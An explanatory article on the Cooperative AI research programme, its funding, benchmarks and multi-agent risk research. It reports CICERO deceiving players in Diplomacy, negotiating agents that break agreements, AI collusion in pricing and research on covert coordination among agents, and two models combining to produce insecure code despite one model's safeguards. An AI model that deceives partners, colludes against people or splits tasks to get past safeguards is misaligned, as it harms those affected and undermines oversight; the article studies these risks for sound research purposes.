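# Cooperative AI: the research programme on cooperation among AI systems and humans

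## What Cooperative AI is, where it came from and who funds it

Cooperative AI is a research programme on how AI systems and people can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. It draws on machine learning, the social sciences and game theory, which is the mathematics of situations where each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Eight researchers, seven of them with posts at the AI laboratory DeepMind, named the programme and set out its scope in a paper in December 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation ("the Foundation"), a charity founded in 2021, has since funded much of the work.

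An ordinary sale shows the kind of problem the programme deals with. A woman would sell her bicycle for anything above £80, and a neighbour would pay up to £120 for it. Any price in between suits both better than no sale. But she would like £115 and he would like £85, so each has a reason to bluff about their limit, and if both bluff hard enough, the sale falls through. This is a cooperation problem, a situation in which agents could all gain by acting together but cannot easily do so. The neighbours have mixed motives because they both want to trade but disagree about the price. Each could hand the haggling to an AI agent, a program that can pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions. The neighbours would then be the principals, the people on whose behalf the agents act, and the sale would depend on how the two AI agents deal with each other.

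### The scope of the field

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define the field as AI research that tries to "help individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". This broad definition covers two self-driving cars negotiating a lane change as well as translation software that helps two people talk. They group the skills involved into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They also warn that without a precise scope, the name would take on related meanings, such as "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI.

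Dafoe and colleagues distinguish Cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match what people intend. Alignment is a problem of vertical coordination, which means getting one agent to serve one principal. In their account, Cooperative AI centres on horizontal coordination, where there are several principals whose preferences all count, and the task is to get them or their agents to cooperate. If the bicycle seller's agent settles for £81 because its training rewarded quick deals, the failure is vertical. The failure is horizontal if both agents serve their principals faithfully but the talks collapse, with one holding out for £118 and the other for £82.

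For this reason the field takes agents' basic preferences as given and largely leaves getting them right to alignment researchers. Dafoe and colleagues note that when alignment succeeds, a person and their machine have purely common interests, which makes them an edge case among cooperation problems. They argue that alignment research gives too little attention to bargaining, trust and credible promises, which become hard when interests differ.

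Part of the case for a separate field is that pure conflict is rare among possible games. The simplest interesting games have two players with two options each. If these games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 of them, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. Pure conflict is rarer still with three players, because two of them can nearly always gain by teaming up, if only against the third. Yet the famous successes of machine learning with more than one player came in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. To test whether machine learning research focuses more on pure conflict than other fields do, Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers by keyword and analysed their citations. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial,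 error and reward) gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research.

The count shows that multi-agent research in machine learning leans towards pure conflict several times more strongly than research in neighbouring fields, although most of its multi-agent citations still went to other work. The researchers describe their keyword method as a rough proxy. The 144 games are a catalogue of possibilities in which every ranking counts once, however often people meet it in life, so they don't show how common pure conflict is in the real world. The researchers say they believe it is rare there too, but they did not measure it. One innocent explanation for the lean, given in the paper, is that two-player games of pure conflict are far easier to solve. In such games, the strategies with the best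 guaranteed results form an equilibrium (a point from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone), and a computer can find it efficiently. Those guarantees disappear when motives are mixed.

Dafoe and colleagues also argued that timing mattered. Cooperation relies on conventions, protocols and precedents, which are hard to change once everyone uses them. They feared that AI systems might spread through society with poor conventions already fixed. They acknowledged that founding a field on this reasoning was a bet that people in game theory, machine learning and political science would have useful conversations they were not otherwise having.

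### From apples and wolves to a named field

DeepMind researchers had been studying mixed motives for some years before the paper. The best-known early experiments are in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). In the game Gathering, two players move around a grid collecting apples worth one point each. Collected apples grow back after a delay. Each player also has a beam, and two hits from it remove the other player for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

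The players were small neural networks that learned which actions brought the most reward in the long run, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit, trained the networks for 40 million steps, and measured how often they fired. The players mostly gathered in peace when apples were plentiful, but learned to shoot when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time.

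Game theorists usually study such conflicts with a table of four payoffs. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The table describes a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (players are tempted to defect by greed) or P > S (they are tempted by fear) holds. The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs such as R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, meets both of these last conditions.

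A grid world has no single action for cooperating, however, so Leibo and colleagues classed whole learned strategies as cooperative or defecting by how aggressive they were. They then played these strategies against one another and calculated the four payoffs from the results. Gathering turned out to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, as did a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves hunt the same prey and both score if they are close together when one catches it.

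The two games were the same on paper, but network size affected behaviour differently in each. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* that larger networks, capable of more complex strategies, fired more often in Gathering at every level of scarcity but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. The reason may be that the difficult skill is teamwork in Wolfpack and marksmanship in Gathering. This matters more for the later programme than the fights over apples, because it suggests that a more capable learner is not necessarily more cooperative, and that the outcome depends on which skills the situation rewards. The networks were tiny by present standards, with two layers of 32 units, and could not reason about each other, so the experiments are better evidence about incentives than about how today's language models behave.

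Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the paper that named the field, first drafted in August 2019. The field's public debut was a one-day online workshop on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The nine organisers included Graepel, the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Cooperative AI*, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) invited papers on subjects including negotiating agents, trust, reputation and market design. The speakers included James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford.

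Six of the organisers then made the case to a wider readership in *Nature* on 6 May 2021, under the headline "machines must learn to find common ground". Hadfield (2021), in *Cooperative AI*, summarises their message as a need for scientists to "reconceive artificial intelligence as deeply social". According to the University of Waterloo, where one of the six works, they asked for more research on cooperative games, on norms and on tools that help people cooperate, done together with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists.

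### The Foundation's money and its people

The Cooperative AI Foundation started with a $15 million commitment from a single philanthropic funder, Macroscopic Ventures, formerly called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Its stated mission is to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". It looks for work that would probably not happen without its help and that could matter over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. It says it prefers research that advances cooperation faster than it advances deception or threats.

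Six trustees govern the Cooperative AI Foundation. Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, is the chair. Three trustees work for large AI companies: Dafoe and Graepel at Google DeepMind, and Horvitz as chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, joined in 2025. Jesse Clifton is a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, the founding donor, so one of the donor's employees sits on the board that oversees its money. Four of the six trustees organised the 2020 workshop. Small fields often have boards like this because few people know the subject well enough to serve on them, but it means that the people who judge whether the programme is succeeding are largely those who proposed it.

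Lewis Hammond directs the research. The Foundation had a managing director but no chief executive until 2026, when it appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, who was due to start that October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). She came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, where she had worked on strategy while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds.

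### Grants, fellowships and a summer school

The table shows a selection of the grants the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed by December 2024 and the further grants it listed in July 2025.

| Recipient | Sum | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | A new laboratory on the game theory and decision theory of advanced AI agents |
| University of Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 | Agents that take account of how other agents learn |
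| University of Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Negotiation and deception in large language models |
| University of Bonn | €172,000 | 2023–2025 | When learning agents come to cooperate without anyone designing them to |
| Stanford University | $500,000 | 2024–2025 | How people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another |
| Harvard University | $213,707 | 2024–2027 | AI support for negotiators in humanitarian crises |
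| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 | How AI systems pick up goals such as spite |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 SEK | 2025–2026 | Ways to measure an AI system's capacity for coercion |

The twelve grants on the 2024 list total roughly $3 million. Three of the Foundation's seven advisers, Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, lead or co-lead projects on the list. Early grants mostly funded basic theory and work on making agents better at cooperating, while the 2025 additions focus more on risks. One of these, 373,000 SEK for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, funds a study of how interacting AI agents might endanger international security.

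It is hard to say whether all this has worked. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, puts new grants in 2024 at £657,000 and says the report mostly covers activities, because many projects were unfinished and it was too early to judge their long-term effect.

Applications for the Foundation's PhD fellowship rose from 150 for 2025 to 240 for 2026, while the number of fellows chosen fell from 16 to 14. The success rate therefore fell from about one in nine to one in seventeen. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, one of the new fellows will look for the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly, and another will plant decoy agents to find out whether other agents try to collude with them. The highest-ranked applicants in that round could also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs. The next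 round, open until 20 December 2026, offers no tuition or living stipend, only $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and some smaller sums. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* generally rules out work on aligning one agent with one principal, a limit on the field that dates from 2020. It also gives lower priority to work on agents that share all their goals, on the grounds that the most important failures occur when goals differ.

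A yearly summer school brings newcomers into the field. In August 2026, 45 people attended the five-day session in Toronto. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* describes talks on AI collusion, on whether AI systems will obey the law and on software that helps divided groups find proposals they can agree on. The team that won the project prize asked whether changing what two bargaining agents know could improve the result with no risk of leaving either side worse off.

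### Contests, and how a contest can reward spite

The Foundation has also supported two public contests, both tied to NeurIPS. A grant of $134,175 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology funded the 2023 contest, which used Melting Pot, a set of test environments for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Entrants' agents had to work with unfamiliar partners in new mixed-motive situations that called for coordination, bargaining and the enforcement of agreements. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, 117 teams made 672 submissions for a share of $10,000 in prizes.

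By 2024 attention had moved to language models. That year's contest used Concordia, software in which language models play characters in an open-ended text world, as in a tabletop role-playing game. The contest aimed to improve agents' cooperative intelligence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* uses a working definition of cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to reach its own goals in ways that also raise the welfare of others, across many settings and partners. An agent that simply gives everything away would score badly, because it would not reach its own goals. The contest drew 197 participants and 878 submissions.

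In a July 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argued that running such a contest fairly is itself a cooperation problem. If all the entries play one another and the prize goes to whichever finishes top, an entrant gains when an opponent does badly. Suppose the game lets entrants make an opponent lose 100 points, undetectably and without losing any themselves. An entrant who cares only about points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about rank always does, and would even give up a few points to do it. With only two entrants, their interests are completely opposed, whatever game they are playing.

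Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants at random into two groups. Each entry plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own. Entrants then never compete for rank with their opponents, so they have no reason for spite. The drawback is that each entry meets about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable measure of its quality. The remedy also fails if outsiders combine the published scores into a single ranking. Oesterheld guesses that spite mattered little in past tournaments of the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, which offered few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, and that richer games like those in Melting Pot may offer more.

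### The $10 million call of 2026

On 11 June 2026 the Foundation announced its largest venture so far, a joint call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, about three times the total of the grants it had listed by the end of 2024. Its partners are the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, with support from Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* explains that the concern is large populations of agents that many organisations build and run. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) makes the same case and adds that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. Google DeepMind builds such agents itself, so it has an obvious stake in this research.

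Applicants can request up to $300,000 for projects lasting one or two years, or up to $1 million for more ambitious work. In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation set a deadline of 8 August and promised decisions in autumn 2026. It does not seem to have published a list of winners yet. Its blog had none on 26 October, when the newest post was from 9 September.

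The aims differ from those of the early grants, most clearly in what the call excludes. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* won't fund work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, including work on general cooperative capabilities, unless there is a clear safety reason for it. It excludes AI that helps people cooperate with one another, which the 2020 paper had counted as part of the field, so the Harvard project on humanitarian negotiation would not qualify. It also excludes toy systems, such as repeated matrix games with no credible route to realistic agents built on the most advanced models. That would probably rule out the Bonn project, which studies simple learners in public-goods games. The funders instead want realistic test environments, ways to predict how populations of agents fail, stress tests of the systems agents use to identify and trust each other,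 and tools for monitoring agents at scale.

The call keeps some of the old programme. It still requires several principals, and it invites work on ways for agents to make believable promises to each other, a theme of the founding paper. The call is also joint, and Schmidt Sciences administers it, so its exclusions are not necessarily the Foundation's own. The 2026 fellows include people working on consensus-building and democratic deliberation, which the call would not fund, and the Foundation plans to revise its research priorities in 2027.

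## Four abilities needed for cooperation, and how far AI systems have them

Dafoe and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate their four skills of cooperation. A car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and communication to interpret a police officer's wave. It would benefit from being able to make a believable commitment when it needs to cross several busy lanes, because other drivers will make room only if they trust it not to stop in their lane. Institutions, such as a well-set congestion charge, can make whole populations of drivers better off.

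### Understanding a partner one has never met

Developers often train cooperating agents by self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. The copies can learn to work very well with each other but still work very badly with anyone else. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner one has never trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the difficulty with a game that has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. They score the lever's points if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

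Two agents that practise together will settle on one of the nine levers and score a full point every time. A pair trained separately will probably have settled on a different one. The rules don't distinguish between the nine, so strangers who choose among them match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. If both choose the odd lever, they get 0.9 every time. Self-play never finds this solution, because an agent playing with itself can always get 1.

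Other-Play, the training method in the paper, also pairs an agent with a copy of itself, but it separately shuffles, for each copy, the labels that make no difference to the rules. "The fourth lever" then means something different to each player, so they can reliably coordinate only on the 0.9 lever. Self-play looks for the strategy that maximises the score J(π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of that strategy. Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged.

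Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same training. Other-Play, which here shuffled the colours of the cards, raised the average with agents from separate runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot.

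Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it doesn't settle every tie between equally good strategies. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two players who try to choose the same one of two levers in each of two rounds. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each rule is optimal under Other-Play, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they won't match in the second round.

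Another approach is to learn how people play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve onion soup. They recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained an agent to play alongside that network. Sixty people recruited online each played in five kitchens with one type of agent. This agent did better than the self-play types in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents tended to keep going in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In the same kitchen, an agent in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) later scored higher with 25 human users than an expert human partner did.

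Language models start with an advantage over these agents, because they have read a great deal about human conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues reported in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (November 2026) that this knowledge can mislead them. In one of their nine games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The light would earn them 10 if they had agreed on a code. Without one, Bob would guess right half the time and the pair would average zero, so removing the wall is better because it guarantees 10 − 5 = 5.

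In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged in its written reasoning that any code was arbitrary, but still chose "light on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, reliably removed the wall. GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when its prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. With that prompt, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. Results for newer models are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer.

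Giving both agents the same short text, with an instruction to avoid any signal whose opposite would work equally well, reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made the agents too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option even where they could have worked out a code as they played.

A similar problem arises in real work. For *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave two coding agents one feature each to add to the same software. The features were compatible but affected overlapping code. Each agent worked in its own copy and could message the other at any time. A program then merged the two versions and tested both features. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the 652 tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Across the five models tested, working in pairs lowered success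 by 30% on average. In a trial of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Khatua and colleagues closely read 50 failed attempts. The most common cause, at 42%, was that one agent clearly announced its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Both leading models date from 2025 and have much stronger successors, so the 25% is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The gap between solo and paired work may have persisted, since the mixed results from the cat-and-dog game suggest that general ability doesn't reliably close it.

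### Communication, promises and lies

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their agreements are not binding. In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, an AI system that played the game and negotiated in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. One part of the system planned moves and another wrote messages to fit the plan.

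Meta stressed its efforts to make CICERO honest. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that they succeeded. In one game CICERO, playing France, plotted with Germany to trick England. It led England to believe that it was protecting the North Sea, then told Germany that they were ready to attack. A system that replans every turn can break a promise that matched its plan at the time, but that doesn't explain this case, because CICERO made the plot before it misled England.

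CICERO did deceive other players, but its strength was mainly tactical. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports two dozen games between CICERO and people. CICERO won nearly all of them, yet it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO to measure how much communication helped. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. CICERO's victories are therefore weak evidence of skill at winning people's cooperation.

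DeepMind's Diplomacy agents negotiated with formal offers instead of English. An offer might be a promise of peace or an exact list of both sides' next moves, and the agents judged its value by simulating the coming turn. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) began with binding agreements. Agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not. They then let some agents break agreements. Those that chose their best move assuming their partners would keep the deal won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

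Punishment removed most of this advantage. Once another player had broken an agreement, a punishing agent switched from maximising its own chance of winning, Vᵢ, to maximising Vᵢ − Vⱼ, where Vⱼ is the offender's chance. When most players punished, frequent cheats won less often than the others. Kramár and colleagues then tuned a cheat to play against six punishers. The best version kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and saved its betrayals for late in the game, when the others could do little about them. It won 1.0–1.7% more often than the punishers. Punishing also lowers an agent's own chance of winning, so agents that went on learning might stop doing it.

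Language models can now negotiate freely in English, but in CooperBench, pairs of coding agents that could talk did not complete significantly more tasks than pairs that could not. They spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes between their edits. The agents were better at agreeing on where each would edit than on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code needed to share.

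### Commitment between agents that could cheat

The founding paper uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the row player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A player always earns half a point more by defecting: 1.5 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 0. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

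Programs can avoid mutual defection if they can read each other's code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the others' programs, and no player can gain by submitting a different one. Suppose both players submit "cooperate if your program is identical to mine, otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 1. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 0, so neither can gain by switching.

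The programs cooperate only if they are identical, and one extra space makes them different. Two well-meaning programmers who write the same rule separately may therefore get 0 each. Like the strangers at the levers, they would need to agree on an arbitrary detail beforehand. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem. With a small probability, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in an unconditional "cooperate", which every earlier step copies. Differences in wording no longer matter, but each program still needs access to the other's real code, which rival companies may not want to share.

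Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a different use of commitment in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A safe Pareto improvement is a change to delegates' instructions that is certain to leave no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played the original game. In the paper's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A country can claim the desert or give way, and it can raise an army or not. Two armed claims lead to a disastrous war, which two unarmed claims would avoid. But an armed country can take advantage of an unarmed one, so both commissions will choose to arm.

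The governments can agree to instruct their commissions to raise no army, but to treat two unarmed claims as if they were as bad as war. To the commissions, this game has the same structure as the one with armies, so they should claim or give way exactly as before. The outcome is as good as it was if at least one would have given way, and they now avoid a war if both would have claimed the desert. Nobody needs to estimate how likely that war was. The argument depends on the commissions treating games with the same structure alike, and on each government being able to check the other's instructions.

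Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since tested some forms of commitment on language models. In *CoopEval*, they put six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, into four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones.

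| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but agents see a partner's past actions | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | The same agents keep playing each other | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% | 100% |

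The version of reputation with the fullest histories did worst, at 23%, although in theory it can support full cooperation, as can the other three arrangements. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history at all. Contracts and mediation did best, although the agents had to design them and vote on the proposals themselves. But the test software guaranteed that payments would arrive and that mediators would follow their plans, a guarantee that someone has to provide outside a test.

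The near-total defection in the first row partly reflects the instruction to maximise one's own points. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026), Perrault and Wilder gave models credits to divide with another model and told them there was no correct answer. Claude Fable 5.1 valued most partners' credits as highly as its own, whether or not future partners would learn of its choices. GPT-5.6 Sol was more generous when future partners would learn of its choices. Reputation can therefore affect some models much more than others. Perrault and Wilder caution that small changes in framing can dramatically alter such behaviour.

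### Institutions for groups of people

Contracts and mediators are small institutions. The founding paper uses "institution" for anything from informal norms to legal systems, and includes tools that help people decide together. In one of these, Polis, people vote on each other's short statements, and the software identifies those that appeal to otherwise opposed groups. Taiwan used Polis in the mid-2010s when working out rules for Uber.

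The best-known experiment with a language model in this role is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements the group might share. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members write criticisms of the chosen draft, and the system produces a revised version.

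The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, modestly above the 50% that would mean no preference. The mediators were ordinary participants chosen at random, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than a trained mediator. Groups were also less divided after the process than before.

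Real politics would be a harder test. The participants discussed questions set by researchers, and no law or budget depended on their answers, so they had little reason to exaggerate their objections or hold out for a better deal. Parties and lobby groups would have such reasons. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a false belief.

A further step would be to let AI systems deliberate in people's place. The Cooperative AI Foundation discussed this idea in a July 2026 blog post, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. The Habermas Machine already delegates in a simple way, by predicting how each member would vote and counting those predictions as votes. But the members then read the winning statement and can object to it. If AI delegates did all the talking and voting, people would need another way to find out whether they had been misrepresented.

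## How AI systems that are safe alone can do harm together

AI delegates that each represent their principal faithfully can still do badly as a group. Much of the Foundation's recent work, including the 2026 funding call, rests on the claim that a group of AI systems can lack a safety property that every member has, or gain a dangerous property that no member has. The resulting danger is called multi-agent risk. It comes from the interaction of AI systems and may not be visible in any one of them. If the claim is right, a developer could test each model thoroughly and still miss the danger.

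### Threats and failed bargains

An early form of the worry came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Jesse Clifton, now a trustee of the Foundation, wrote its 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict among very advanced AI systems. On this view, threats matter because whoever makes one deliberately picks an outcome the other side dreads, while most disasters cause suffering as a by-product. Suppose two AI systems each control vast resources, and one serves people who care a great deal about preventing suffering. The other could threaten to create suffering, even if it had no interest in suffering itself, and might carry out the threat if the first refused to give in.

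Failed bargains matter because that is when parties carry out their threats. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* why more capable negotiators might not avoid such failures. A more intelligent bicycle seller would still have an incentive to bluff, though she would risk only a lost sale. The s-risk argument is about how bad a failed bargain could be. It doesn't estimate how likely one is, and no AI system yet controls anything like the resources it assumes.

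### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Foundation organised the 2025 report, which has 44 authors and focuses more on existing AI systems. In it, Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | Do people want cooperation? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | The agents make choices that don't fit together |
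| Conflict | Different, but partly compatible | Yes | The agents miss an outcome that all of them would prefer |
| Collusion | Often competing | No | The agents cooperate at someone else's expense |

The researchers produced miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both, and each chose a move. The two specialised drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, while a pair without the special training did so in 2. Each specialised driver was following its own rules correctly, so the experiment shows that correct behaviours can conflict. It gives little evidence of how often they will, because the researchers built the clash into the training and a real car would normally know which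 country it was in.

Conflict covers much more than fighting, including the overuse of shared resources. In tests that Hammond and colleagues cite, language models shared resources such as the fish in a lake, where each model gains by taking more but all lose if the stock collapses. Even the most advanced of the 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, avoided collapse in only 54% of runs. Hammond and colleagues' example of collusion is German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high.

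Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They see no similar reason to expect less conflict or collusion, since more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that harm others.

### What makes these failures more likely

The report lists seven risk factors, which can overlap.

| Risk factor | How it does harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
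| Information asymmetries | Agents hide or misstate what only they know | A trading agent trained for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small faults spread or grow among connected agents | News stories lost facts as a model kept rewriting them |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents with harmful traits | Cooperation declined over successive generations of GPT-4 agents, but not of Claude agents |
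| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another set off a runaway loop | Trading algorithms worsened the 2010 "flash crash", when US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats | The Soviet Union built an automatic system for nuclear retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group acts on a goal, or has an ability, that no member has | Termites build mounds that no single termite could build |
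| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine agents, or attack the links between them | Two models together did harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone |

The termites stand in for an AI example because, as of early 2025, the researchers knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent. The example in the last row comes closest to a group gaining a dangerous ability. Two models asked to produce insecure code each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but 43% of the time together. Alone, the more capable model was safe because of its safeguards, while the weaker model, which had none, was safe only because it lacked the skill.

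Network effects can make a fault serious even if it would hardly matter in one system. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for humor or for teenagers, and answered the questions using each new version. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time is enough to produce that fall, and an editor who saw only one rewrite might let a loss that small pass. However, the test doesn't separate falsehoods from omissions. GPT-3.5 could miss a question because the rewrite had left out the answer, which is natural in a humorous version for teenagers.

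Networks can also make agents fail at the same time. Many agents run on the same few underlying models, so a flaw in one model can appear in thousands of seemingly unrelated products.

The ability to make believable commitments can rescue a deal, as contracts did for the language models in *CoopEval*, but it also makes threats believable. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer give the order. Nobody could easily call it off, which deterred attackers but would also have made a false alarm disastrous. Hammond and colleagues fear that AI agents will give people more reasons to build such systems, since a threat is more believable when no human can step in. Two sides might also race to commit first and end up bound to incompatible demands.

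One proposed safeguard is to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions, though this doesn't guarantee control. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system targeted a British plane. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system, and both people on board died.

### Agents that would wait alone but not together

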